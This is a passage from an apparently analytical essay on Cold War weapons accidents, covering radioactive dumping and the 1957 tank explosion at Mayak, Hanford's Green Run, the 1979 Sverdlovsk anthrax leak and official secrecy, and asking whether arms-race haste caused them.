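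Standring and colleagues similarly estimate a total of over 100 petabecquerels, or about 2.7 million curies, for 1949 to 1956. They estimate that 98 percent of it entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951. Nearly all of it was therefore dumped after the first Soviet bomb test. The American monopoly had ended, but the Soviet government now wanted many more bombs, and the temporary arrangement had to handle a much larger output than it was designed for.

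In 1950, 41 villages with 23,500 inhabitants stood downstream of the plant, according to Standring and colleagues. Other estimates of the number exposed go up to about 30,000, the figure in *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation*. Most villagers drank the river water, bathed in it, watered their gardens with it and grazed their cattle on the banks. On the upper river, wells supplied only 9 percent of the population. Strontium from the water collected in people's bones, and mud on the banks irradiated anyone who came near. In the second half of 1952, radiation on the shore of the pond at Metlino, seven kilometres from the outlet, was 5.4 roentgens an hour. A woman washing clothes there for three hours would have received more than a plant worker's annual dose limit.

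Nobody measured the radioactivity of the Techa River until the summer of 1951. The results shocked the plant's specialists, and a commission under the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov told the plant to reduce the discharges. The plant redirected much of the waste to Lake Karachay, a shallow bog on its land that had no outlet. The big releases into the Techa ended that November, only four months after the first measurements.

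The speed of the change suggests that the managers had not fully understood what they were doing to the river. They could probably have stopped sooner, since the bog had been there all along and plutonium production continued after the switch. They knew that people lived along the river, and Kosenko insists they also knew the villagers drank from it. When she later asked some of the managers why they had not at least dug wells, they said they had hoped the river would dilute the waste until nobody noticed it. They had therefore accepted a risk without knowing how large it was.

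The later response is harder to connect with the arms race. The first complete ban on using the river water came in December 1952, more than a year after the measurements. Because the orders were secret, local officials told villagers that the water carried bacteria or gave other vague reasons, and most people went on using it. The Directorate asked the Ministry of Health to add something harmless to the river to discourage people from drinking the water, but the ministry refused. At Metlino, half of the 30 new wells were dry. In 1954 the state provided enough money to supply clean water to four of the 39 villages in Kosenko's count. Beginning in 1953, about 7,500 people had to leave 20 settlements. By then they had received most of their dose, and village averages ranged from 0.035 to 1.7 sieverts.

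Kosenko reports that doctors diagnosed 1,159 villagers with chronic radiation sickness, an illness caused by high doses over a long period. A Soviet medical review later found that some of these diagnoses lacked sufficient grounds. The symptoms also fitted brucellosis and other common infections, and nobody had examined the villagers before the dumping began. But only half of the exposed population ever had a check-up, so the records may also miss genuine cases.

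Lake Karachay was a temporary solution that became permanent. In spring 1967, after a drought exposed the lake bed, wind spread radioactive dust over 1,800 square kilometres where 41,500 people lived. Kosenko puts the radioactivity now in the lake at 120 million curies, about 40 times what the plant released into the Techa.

### The explosion of 29 September 1957

The plant kept its most radioactive liquid in 20 stainless steel tanks, each in an underground concrete cell. Kosenko gives each tank's capacity as 250 cubic metres but also says that tank 14 held 256. Johnston's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957* gives a capacity of about 300, which fits better with the contents of tank 14. NTI's *Mayak Production Association* describes the tanks as temporary storage.

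Radioactive decay heated the waste, so each tank needed constant cooling. In the first design, the tanks stood in water. As liquid evaporated from them, they grew lighter and floated upward, which broke their seals and let waste leak into the cooling water. The plant later changed the system so that water flowed between each tank and the wall of its cell. Several of the instruments for measuring the temperature and liquid level broke in the first years of operation. According to Kosenko, the plant hardly monitored the chemistry inside the tanks, because its task was to make plutonium and storing waste came second.

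Workers filled tank 14 between 9 March and 10 April 1957. In September its temperature control failed and the tank received too little cooling water. The liquid boiled away and left 70 to 80 tons of dry salts, which kept heating themselves until they reached between 330 and 350 degrees Celsius. The salts were mainly sodium nitrate, which supplies oxygen, and sodium acetate, which burns. The dry mixture could explode much as gunpowder does.

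At about 3 p.m. on 29 September, the duty technician saw a lot of yellow smoke above the tanks and suspected an electrical fault. Four men in gas masks went down into the corridor and felt their way through the smoke. They found nothing wrong with the wiring but noticed that it was very hot. They switched on the ventilation and returned to the surface without measuring the radiation. At 4:22, the tank exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT and threw off a 160-ton concrete slab. The men were clear of the tanks by then, and none was seriously hurt.

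The explosion released about 20 million curies, nearly seven times as much as the plant had put into the Techa. About 90 percent of this fell on or near the site. The remaining 2 million curies rose about a kilometre, and within 11 hours the wind had carried them north-east in a strip some 300 kilometres long. Fallout was reliably detectable over an area of up to 23,000 square kilometres, where 270,000 people lived. The dangerous part was much smaller, at about 1,000 square kilometres with some 10,000 inhabitants. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) describes the explosion as one of the first major nuclear accidents to contaminate the wider environment, along with the one at Windscale in Britain shortly afterwards.

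The authorities reacted faster than they had on the Techa. They began measuring radiation outside the plant the next day, and within two weeks they had moved about 1,100 people out of the nearest villages. At Berdyanish, 12.5 kilometres from the tank, residents who stayed would have received an estimated 2.5 sieverts in a month and 8.5 in a year, enough to kill many of them. The authorities took much longer to evacuate villages further away, emptying seven about 250 days after the explosion and another 12 between 11 and 22 months after it. In the meantime, residents ate food from contaminated fields, since inspectors removed only 2 to 3 percent of the local supply.

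Estimates of the dose to the first evacuees vary. Kosenko gives an average of 0.52 sieverts, and Standring and colleagues give 0.57 for the bone marrow. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* puts the external dose at the equivalent of 0.65 to 1.3 sieverts.

The death toll is even less certain. The explosion killed nobody immediately. Medical examinations found no acute radiation sickness among the villagers, so they do not support the widely repeated claim that at least 200 people died of it. Epidemiologists followed 21,427 of the exposed residents for 50 years and attributed about 26 of their 1,039 deaths from solid cancers to the radiation, though the statistical uncertainty allows anything from almost none to about twice as many. For the whole strip, a rough calculation gives about 290 cancer deaths. It multiplies the residents' combined dose, which Standring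 and colleagues put at 5,800 person-sieverts, by the usual assumed 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert.

Neither number includes the soldiers who cleaned up the site so that the plant could keep working. At least 20,000 of them came from military construction units, and no record of their doses has turned up. The examinations may also have missed deaths among young children. Iran Khaerzamanov, who lived in Berdyanish, said that after the cloud passed over their garden, his ten-month-old daughter fell ill and died within days. He said many other small children in the village died too.

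Mayak is best known for this explosion, which the Soviet government hid for more than 30 years, but the explosion is weaker evidence that the arms race raised accepted risk than the radiation doses or the dumping. It came eight years after the first Soviet bomb. The composition of the waste in the tank showed that the fuel had left the reactor only about a year earlier, so the waste was not left over from the original rush. The storage method did date from the early years. It depended on constant cooling and had unreliable instruments, and the managers had eight years to improve it. Kosenko's account contains no evidence that replacing a broken gauge would have reduced plutonium output, or that anyone had warned the managers that a dry tank could explode. They knew that the instruments had failed and kept filling tanks anyway, which looks more like the ordinary negligence described earlier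 than a decision to accept danger because of the Americans.

### Hanford under the same rivalry

The United States made its plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state, and was at least as eager for it as the Soviet Union was. If rivalry alone determined how much danger a program accepted, Hanford and Mayak should have similar records.

*Correction of confidence intervals* reports that workers at Mayak received substantially larger external radiation doses than workers at Hanford. Workers at Mayak's chemical and metal plants also inhaled much more plutonium, on average, than Americans who did similar work. Contamination outside the plants differed too. A 1990 report by Thomas Cochran and Robert Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council, as summarised by the anti-nuclear newsletter WISE, found many hazards at American weapons sites but none known to have approached the Soviet levels of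 contamination.

Hanford nevertheless put off some of the same work. It also stored its waste in underground steel tanks that were not built to last. Dozens of them later leaked into the soil, though none exploded as tank 14 did. Its early reactors discharged radioactive cooling water into the Columbia River. In December 1949, just as the heaviest dumping in the Techa began, Hanford's operators deliberately released a cloud of radioactive iodine in an experiment known as the Green Run. They dissolved fuel that had cooled for much less than the usual time, and they did not tell the people living downwind. The Green Run exposed far fewer people to far less radiation than the Techa dumping did, but it was more directly connected to the rival's program, because its apparent purpose was to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air.

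The comparison suggests that rivalry made both governments willing to expose outsiders without asking them, but that it doesn't fully explain the enormous difference in scale. The race may explain part of that difference, because the Soviet Union was behind and had more to gain from each month saved. The Soviet Union was also much poorer after the war, and its engineers had less experience. Each of these factors would have made Soviet exposures larger, so a comparison of only two plants can't separate their effects.

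### Cheap plutonium and the production plan

Many of the failures at Mayak can be explained without the arms race. Soviet factories of all kinds had to meet production plans, and no independent regulator could stop them. Brown writes that the plant's leaders, working on a shoestring budget, cut corners on training, buildings, worker safety and radiation monitoring to save money.

The Russian historian Irina Bochkareva places the emphasis differently, writing that the country's leaders wanted plutonium as quickly as possible, whatever the cost, and did not make protecting workers a priority. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile in light of what the money bought. Stalin set aside platinum and gold for the program, and technicians at Mayak handled plutonium solutions in platinum vessels and gold funnels because these metals resist corrosion. But the workshop that turned the plutonium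 into metal had no showers. The program bought expensive equipment that helped produce plutonium but spent little on equipment that only protected people.

Production plans caused at least one accident on their own. On 15 March 1953, a shift supervisor named Alexandr Karatygin poured plutonium solution from two containers into one. Because one container held five unrecorded litres, the combined amount was enough to start a nuclear chain reaction, and he lost both legs. According to an unnamed senior official in the Russian nuclear ministry, middle managers kept a hidden reserve of plutonium in case they fell short of the plan and angered their superiors. Managers at a civilian factory would probably also have kept hidden reserves if they feared punishment for missing a target.

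Officials also left some villagers in place to save money. In March 1957, D. I. Ilyin, the head of the plant's radiation monitoring service, recommended that the authorities stop resettling people from Muslyumovo and the villages below it on the Techa. This would save at least 70 million rubles, and the plant and the ministry agreed. Resettling farmers would not have slowed the reactors, so the decision gave the Soviet Union no advantage over the United States. The same is true of the missing wells. In the earlier inequality, officials seem to have set the harm to villagers, *H*, so low that even a small saving outweighed it, with or without a rival.

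The arms race was still relevant, because the plan targets came from it. Around 1950 the government demanded a drastic increase in plutonium for bombs, and this demand made the tanks overflow into the river. Yevgeny Mikerin, a veteran of the Soviet nuclear industry, described a more direct link in an interview reproduced as *Yevgeny Ilyich Mikerin (born 1928)*. He said the chemical plant was so dirty that there were plans to close it and build a better one. According to him, the government instead decided to rebuild the old plant and greatly increase its output, because the Cold War had begun and the country needed to show that it had enough nuclear weapons. That would be a clear case of officials postponing safety work because of a rival, but the evidence is one man's recollection in an unofficial copy of the interview.

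Rivalry with the United States gave the Soviet Union more reason to dissolve fuel before it had cooled and to unload a damaged reactor by hand in the winter of 1949. Those two decisions are the best evidence from Mayak that the arms race led officials to accept a danger they knew about. The people harmed were mostly workers, soldiers and prisoners inside the plant. Even without the rivalry, the Soviet Union might well have built a plutonium plant with poor safety and little concern for its neighbours. The race explains why there was so much waste, but not why nobody warned the villagers or gave them clean water.

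## Secrecy: the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979

Soviet officials banned villagers from using water from the Techa River but kept the reason secret, and most of the villagers went on using it. The hurry to build a bomb cannot explain that. Secrecy can make a weapons program more dangerous even when nobody is rushing, and Sverdlovsk is the clearest example among the four cases because there is so little evidence of haste there.

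Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, was a city of 1.2 million people and a centre of the arms industry, and the government kept most foreigners out. The laboratory stood on a military base called Compound 19. It lay outside the city when the army set it up in 1949, but within 15 years the city had grown around it. According to Scientific American, the Ministry of Defence nevertheless turned the laboratory into a production plant in the 1960s. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped through an exhaust system that was missing a filter. They drifted south over an army base, a residential district and a ceramics factory. People began to fall ill two days later, and at least 66 died over the next six weeks.

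### How investigators found the source

The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. Chas Bartolome (2022) describes how its account grew more detailed. In 1980 officials blamed contaminated animal feed, and in 1986 they attributed the infection to cattle remains that a slaughterhouse had ground into bone meal. Two years later, Soviet physicians told American audiences about 96 patients, all with anthrax of the gut or skin.

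The explanation was believable because anthrax had occurred in the region's livestock since before the revolution. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was then known about the disease, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). He also wanted to check it in Sverdlovsk, but he needed Soviet permission. Meselson (1986) recounts in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* that he had to ask the head of the Pugwash Conferences, an international organisation of scientists, to renew a request that had already failed once.

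Meselson's team of American and Russian researchers got permission to visit the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he privately told President Bush that the outbreak had come from a biological weapons facility. That May, a Moscow newspaper printed his statement that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had admitted a military cause. He gave no details. The team arrived in June and returned in August 1993.

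The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other evidence. It obtained a list of 68 names that the government had used to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and the notes of local pathologists. The pathologists had also kept tissue from the autopsies. Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that this material showed the victims had inhaled the spores. That was hard to reconcile with tainted meat, but it did not show where the spores had come from.

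*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* describes how the team looked for the source by asking relatives and survivors where each patient had been in the first week of April. The researchers knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, and marked on a map where each had probably spent the day. For 57 of them, that location was in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, with Compound 19 at its northern end. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

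Five patients made it possible to date the release to Monday 2 April. They lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, the army base next to Compound 19. The classes began that morning and the men went home every evening, so they must have inhaled the spores during the day, and no earlier than that Monday. The first recorded illness began on 4 April. Between those dates, according to weather observations from the city's airport, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from about four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of observations. Sheep and cattle died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

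Bad meat would not explain why the cases lay in a strip downwind. That strip, the reservists and the dead livestock make the location of the source one of the best-established facts about the four accidents.

The number of deaths is less certain. The researchers removed three people from the official list because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* also gives a witness estimate of about 105. The estimate may not be independent, since a scientist at the plant gave the same number to Ken Alibek, the former deputy director of the Soviet program.

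Geneticists later examined the autopsy tissue. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* placed the bacterium in a group found across Europe and Asia, which fits reports that the army had first isolated it in the Russian city of Kirov. Some Western analysts had suspected that Soviet scientists had engineered a deadlier form. This was ruled out 37 years after the leak, when Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed the genome from two victims and found an ordinary natural strain with no sign of genetic engineering. The genetic work adds little to the evidence about the source, since a natural strain could also have come from an infected animal.

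Some people in Russia dispute that the spores came from the base. In a 1998 interview quoted by Wampler and Blanton, General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the defence ministry objected that investigators had found four different strains, and that people had fallen ill 50 kilometres away but not on the base. Sahl and colleagues found no mixture of strains in their two samples, although other samples may differ. Yevstigneyev's claims about where people fell ill are wrong. The official list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19, and the victims 50 kilometres away were sheep and a cow, not people.

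### The missing filter

The best-known explanation of why the spores escaped comes from Alibek's 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*. He describes the plant as the busiest of its kind, with three shifts working around the clock. At the end of one shift, a technician removed a clogged exhaust filter and left his supervisor, Lieutenant Colonel Nikolai Chernyshov, a note asking for a replacement. Army rules required Chernyshov to record this in the logbook, but he did not. The next manager read the log, saw nothing unusual and started the machines. A worker noticed the missing filter several hours later.

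Alibek was not there and pieced his account together from people who had been at the plant and officers who had run the clean-up. Scientific American gives a different account, based on interviews with people in the city and colleagues of those inside, and on published accounts by defectors. In this version, the day crew took out two filters to check them and told the operations centre not to use that equipment, but the night crew never got the message. Another filter burst under the extra load. The workers noticed at once but needed three hours to shut everything down.

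Both accounts include a missing filter and a failed handover between shifts, and both put the release at night. But evidence from the reservists and the wind suggests it happened during the day. A filter left off at a morning shift change would fit that evidence better, though neither account describes one.

Alibek's date for the leak, Friday 30 March, is also doubtful because the reservists had not yet arrived that day. He suggests that the KGB altered the medical records to hide the date, but Meselson's team dated the reservists' classes from interviews and a diary, not from hospital files. Alibek also writes that nearly all the night-shift workers at the ceramics factory were dead within a week. Meselson's team found 18 patients among the factory's day workers, who numbered about 1,500.

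Other writers support the filter story but don't make it much more certain. Leitenberg, in *Correcting The Congressional Testimony of Dr. David Morens*, attributes it to Chernyshov's own narrative. But in Alibek's book, Chernyshov refuses to speak, and a colleague tells the story in front of him while he sits with trembling hands. The pages that Leitenberg lists among his sources tell the story in Alibek's words. Leitenberg's 2012 history of the program, written with Raymond Zilinskas, also draws on Russian sources, who describe a defect in the exhaust air system. One of them puts the release in the evening or night of 2 to 3 April, which raises the same problem with the wind.

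Jeanne Guillemin, the sociologist who directed the team's interviews, made the narrower claim, in a passage quoted by Wampler and Blanton, that the evidence proves the plume came from Compound 19. The team's paper explicitly left the cause of the release open. David Hoffman likewise writes, in an extract from *The Dead Hand* on AbeBooks, that what exactly happened there "is still unknown". A missing filter is the most likely cause, but the explanation for why it was missing rests on second-hand testimony.

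That testimony is weak evidence that haste caused the leak. Alibek writes that Chernyshov was in as much of a hurry to get home as his workers, which he finds natural on a Friday evening, though the leak happened on a Monday if the date of 2 April is correct. Wanting to get home is also not the same as being under schedule pressure. The three shifts suggest strong demand for output, but many factories work this way, and none of these accounts mentions a deadline, a raised target or a refusal to stop for a new filter. Writing a line in a logbook would have taken almost no time. On the available evidence, the failure looks like ordinary negligence.

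The decision to expand the plant inside a growing city looks more like accepted risk. An army facility in Kirov had already leaked anthrax into that city's sewers in 1953. The army also seems to have used weaker barriers than other parts of the program. Alibek worked for Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian agency that developed biological weapons alongside the army. In 1981 he showed one of its buildings to a Communist Party official and General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who commanded the army's biological directorate. Lebedinsky joked about how much glass the building needed and said his own installations did without it. The official told him that such precautions might have prevented the Sverdlovsk leak. If Alibek remembered the exchange correctly, army commanders knew of better protection and did not use it. He does not say whether they had rejected it to save time, to save money or out of habit.

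### Racing a rival that had stopped

The United States had publicly given up biological weapons almost ten years before the leak. The Soviet program was beginning a massive expansion just as the two countries signed the 1972 ban, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

A state can race a rival that has stopped if its officials do not believe it has. Veterans of the Soviet program have since claimed that they thought the American announcement was a trick. If so, they feared a competitor that did not exist, much as Roosevelt had feared a German bomb. Their explanation may be sincere, but it also gives people who broke a treaty an excuse, and it would need support from documents of the 1970s.

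In the chapter on his later work in Kazakhstan, Alibek describes a broader fear, shared by most of his colleagues, that war between the superpowers was inevitable. He mentions Ronald Reagan's arms build-up, the war in Afghanistan and the American missiles bound for Western Europe. None of these was a biological weapon, and all came after April 1979. They may explain why the program expanded in the 1980s but not why a filter was missing in 1979.

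The Soviet Union may also have seen the American withdrawal as a chance to have a whole class of weapons to itself. This would still be rivalry in a broad sense, but with much less reason to hurry, because a pause to improve the filters would not give a lead to a rival that wasn't working on the weapon. In the inequality introduced earlier, *R*, the value of denying the rival a lead, would be small.

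Competition inside the Soviet government is better documented. After the accident, party leaders suspended work at Sverdlovsk, and the army lobbied hard to resume it. Biopreparat argued that its civilian appearance would make the work easier to hide. In 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a decree moving production to a Biopreparat site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Alibek also writes that many of the nation's leaders had not known about the production. They could not have weighed its dangers against the American threat.

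Hendrycks and colleagues cite Sverdlovsk as an accident that happened without significant competitive pressure. Their account is therefore closer to the evidence than that of Stafford and colleagues, who mention such leaks in a passage on arms races. The Cold War helps explain why the plant existed. But Sverdlovsk is weaker evidence that arms races raise accepted risk than Baikonur, where there was at least a documented deadline, and much weaker evidence than the damaged reactor at Mayak.

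### What doctors and residents did not know

Officers at the base knew about the leak within hours, but accounts disagree about whom they told. Scientific American reports that the commander informed the defence ministry in Moscow, which told him to keep quiet. According to Alibek, nobody alerted the ministry or the city. But he adds that the plant reported Chernyshov's mistake as soon as people began to die, and that a military delegation flew in a week after the leak. In both accounts, the city's doctors had to find out for themselves what was killing their patients.

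Doctors identified anthrax on 11 April. According to the case table in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 21 people had died by the end of that day, and at least 27 of those who died later had not yet fallen ill. Anthrax can stay dormant in the lungs for weeks. The most common interval between exposure and illness was nine or ten days, and the longest in a fatal case was 43. Antibiotics can stop the disease if people take them before symptoms appear, so a warning on 3 April would have given doctors time to protect many of those who died. It is impossible to calculate how many they would have saved, because they would also have had to find the people who had been downwind.

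Even after the diagnosis, health workers had the wrong explanation for the outbreak. They gave antibiotics to patients' households, disinfected kitchens and tested meat. Police shot stray dogs, and inspectors burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on roads from the south. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and many of the victims had inhaled the spores at work, so their workmates were in more danger than families who lived outside the strip. A vaccination campaign covered the district, but it did not begin until mid-April.

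Some of the delay came from ignorance. A general who took part in the clean-up told Alibek that the army had expected the deaths to end within days and could not understand why they continued. The medical estimate of the incubation period at the time was only two to six days, so even an honest army would probably have told doctors to stop the antibiotics too soon.

Alibek also believes that the cover-up turned a medical emergency into a small epidemic, because workers who hosed down streets and roofs stirred the spores up again. Meselson's team found that few, if any, people were likely to have inhaled spores in this way. New fatal cases declined steadily from week to week, as one would expect after a single exposure.

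Alibek heard that Yeltsin, the highest civilian official in the region, went to Compound 19 in a rage and demanded to be let in, and that guards turned him away on the orders of Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov. KGB officers posing as doctors took false death certificates to the victims' families. To make the meat story more convincing, the authorities imprisoned several black-market traders for selling contaminated meat.

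### Concealment in the four accidents

| Accident | First public explanation | Who lacked important facts | When the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | A routine test after which everyone exposed was well | Marshall Islanders, and doctors treating the Japanese fishermen | The exposure within weeks, the full extent of the fallout after almost a year |
| Mayak, 1957 | Northern lights, according to a local newspaper | Villagers and the Soviet public | 1989, after almost 32 years |
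| R-16, 1960 | An air crash that killed Marshal Nedelin | The hospital at first, and the public | 1989, after 28 years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Contaminated meat | Doctors, residents and the regional party chief | 1992, after 13 years, though Russian officials later denied it again |

The American government could not have hidden Castle Bravo for long, because the Japanese fishing boat reached its home port two weeks after the test, outside American control and in a country with a free press. The Soviet accidents all happened deep inside a state that controlled its newspapers, and they stayed secret until that state began to relax its controls or collapsed. This difference in secrecy reflects the two political systems more than the arms race between them.

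Secrecy also increases risk before anything goes wrong, because nobody outside the program can inspect it. At Mayak, officials used secrecy as an excuse for not measuring the waste that went into the river. The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections, and a Soviet program that officially did not exist could hardly have had an independent safety inspector. Residents of Sverdlovsk had no way to object to the plant near their homes, because its work was secret. The program had also hidden at least one earlier disaster. In 1971, after a field test on an island in the Aral Sea, smallpox infected ten people and killed three of them. The outbreak became widely known only in 2002.

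Concealment can lower *H* in the earlier inequality, the harm as officials value it, because an accident that nobody hears about has few consequences for them. Chernyshov was never punished, and Alibek writes that an inquiry would have raised too many awkward questions even within the government. Secrecy can therefore make officials willing to run more risk even when no rival is close.

During an accident, secrecy keeps information from the people treating the injured. After the R-16 exploded, officials refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the military disclosed it only after the doctors had asked several times. In 1954, the United States would not tell Japanese doctors what the Bravo fallout contained, so Japanese scientists had to analyse the ash from the boat themselves. The delay at Baikonur was probably short and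 cannot explain many of the deaths there, since most of the victims died on the pad. Delay did far more harm in Sverdlovsk, where people kept falling ill for six weeks.

After an accident, secrecy keeps other programs from learning from it. Alibek ran a plant doing the same kind of work as Compound 19, but he learned about the leak through gossip. He found out in 1984 that Chernyshov was on his own staff, and only because a colleague taunted Chernyshov over tea. Another officer told him that in the year after the leak, a container of anthrax had fallen open on the way to a storage bunker. The officer closed it, ordered disinfectant and did not tell his superiors. *Biohazard* also unintentionally illustrates the problem. Alibek had been a senior official in the Soviet weapons establishment, but four decades after the Mayak explosion he describes it as damage to a military reactor in 1958,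 which is wrong about both the year and the type of accident.

Safety in the program improved a little after the leak. Alibek writes that he applied some lessons of Sverdlovsk to the factories under his control. At Stepnogorsk, workers had cleared the ground of vegetation, partly because contaminated bushes had been a problem in 1979. Safety in the R-16 program improved more, as its new chairman tightened the rules within months. An organisation can keep secrets from outsiders and still correct itself, provided that somebody inside investigates and circulates the findings. The R-16 program had such an inquiry, but the authorities at Sverdlovsk avoided a thorough one.

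The Americans kept quiet about Mayak too. The CIA had reports of the explosion from about 1959 but made nothing public until 1977, when it released files under the Freedom of Information Act. By then Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile, had described the disaster in *New Scientist*, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority had dismissed his account as rubbish. Critics suspected that the CIA wanted to spare the American nuclear industry embarrassment, but it may equally have wanted to protect its informants. The operators of the waste tanks at Hanford would have learned little about the chemistry from the CIA's early reports, which were vague about the cause, but the reports could still have prompted someone to ask whether such a tank could explode.

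American officials, by contrast, spoke publicly about Sverdlovsk in March 1980, and accusing the Soviet Union served their interests. Some of their claims were wrong. They described an explosion, and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1986 that as much as ten kilograms of spores had escaped. Meselson's team put the amount at less than a gram, an estimate that former American weapons scientists ridiculed. Leitenberg points out that an American health official still repeated the explosion story to a congressional committee in 2024.

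### Which facts security required

A government with dangerous rivals has good reasons to keep some things secret. Knowing a weapon's design, production methods or stockpile size could help an enemy copy it or defend against it. Concealing an accident may also hide a temporary weakness. In October 1960, the Soviet Union had good reason not to announce that its new missile had failed and that the commander of its missile forces was dead.

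These reasons for secrecy do not cover the facts that outsiders needed most, none of which would have shown the Americans how to make a weapon. The villagers on the Techa needed to know that the water was radioactive. The doctors at Baikonur needed the name of a poison, which the military finally gave them without revealing the missile's design. Sverdlovsk's doctors could have saved lives if they had known the disease, the date of the leak and the direction of the wind.

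Admitting the leak would have revealed that the Soviet Union was probably breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Alibek gives this as a main reason for the cover-up, since the truth would have embarrassed the leadership and caused an international crisis. But the army could have warned doctors without admitting to a weapons program. The convention permits research on defences against biological weapons, including vaccines, and officials at Compound 19 later claimed that they had done only vaccine research. A false story about a vaccine laboratory would have been as useful to the government as the one about meat and harder to disprove, and doctors would have known to look for people who had breathed the spores.

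The conflict between secrecy and medical care was more difficult after Castle Bravo, because the composition of the fallout mattered to the doctors treating the fishermen but also contained clues to the bomb's design. Still, the United States could have warned people about fallout and given medical advice without publishing a full analysis. Withholding the analysis also did not protect the secret for long, because the fishermen's boat had already carried ash to Japan on its deck.

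Soviet secrecy often failed to hide accidents from the United States, the adversary it was meant to keep uninformed. The CIA knew of the Mayak explosion within about two years and collected rumours about the R-16 accident. After the first reports from Sverdlovsk, American analysts re-examined satellite images from the spring of 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. The Americans' information was incomplete and partly wrong, but they knew more about these accidents than most Soviet citizens living nearby.

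## Would the accidents have happened without a race?

Evidence from the four programs alone cannot settle how often haste leads to disaster or whether the same accidents would have happened without the rush, but evidence from other programs can help.

### The selection problem

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four of 40 rushed weapons programs had a serious accident, compared with one of 40 similar but unhurried programs. The accident rate would be 10 percent with haste and 2.5 percent without it. But if four of the unhurried programs had accidents too, both rates would be 10 percent and haste would make no difference. A historian who lists only the accidents in rushed programs would produce the same list in both cases.

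Even the first version would be weak evidence. If haste had no effect and five accidents were distributed at random among the 80 programs, at least four would be in the rushed group about 18 percent of the time.

Nobody has a real count of this kind, partly because some accidents have been kept more secret than others. In 2002 the Norwegian environmental group Bellona asked the Russian defence ministry about reactor accidents and failures on 15 Soviet submarines. *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* (Alimov 2003) reports that the navy's commander-in-chief admitted to one of the accidents, which had just been the subject of a Hollywood film.

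A list of disasters is still useful, because a dated order or a refused warning can show that haste caused a particular accident, whatever happened elsewhere. The refusal to drain the R-16 is evidence of this kind. But we cannot learn from it how many other marshals set foolish deadlines without an accident.

### Explanations that need no race

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. If Perrow is right, reactors and missiles should fail in rushed and unhurried programs alike, while simpler operations stay safe. The R-16 accident fits his theory well,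 since the engine started when a switch, live batteries and burst membranes combined in a way the crew had not considered. The missing filter at Sverdlovsk does not fit, because anyone at the plant could have predicted the result.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested Perrow's theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with the more optimistic view of researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They believed that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if their leaders put safety first, provide backups and train people constantly. American nuclear weapons should have supported the optimists, because the United States took great care over them, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota,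 mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to nuclear-armed interceptors. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, though the optimists can reply that none of the close calls ended in a nuclear explosion.

Some of Sagan's cases suggest that complexity and rivalry are hard to separate. In the same crisis, the Air Force hurried its first Minuteman missiles in Montana onto alert. The second launch control centre, meant as a check on the first, was not ready, so the Air Force improvised safeguards. Through much of the 1960s, the United States kept some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 and scattered plutonium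 over the ice. A state that expects an attack at short notice builds systems with little slack, so tight coupling may be one way a race causes accidents.

Soviet institutions, with their production plans and lack of independent regulators, could also explain the accidents. If these institutions made the weapons plants dangerous, Soviet civilian industry should have a similar safety record, and American and British programs in the same race should have better ones. The problems should also persist after the rivalry eases.

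The technology was also new. Engineers make mistakes with machines that nobody has built before, and they learn from those mistakes. We would therefore expect accidents in every country to cluster in the early years of a technology and then become rarer, even if the rivalry continues. A race could make the early years worse by putting more machines into service before anyone has learned much.

If rivalry itself contributes to accidents, they should be most frequent when officials feel most threatened, and there should be evidence that officials skipped safety steps to save time.

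### The Windscale fire of October 1957

Eleven days after the tank exploded at Mayak, workers at Windscale, on England's north-west coast, found one of their two plutonium reactors on fire.

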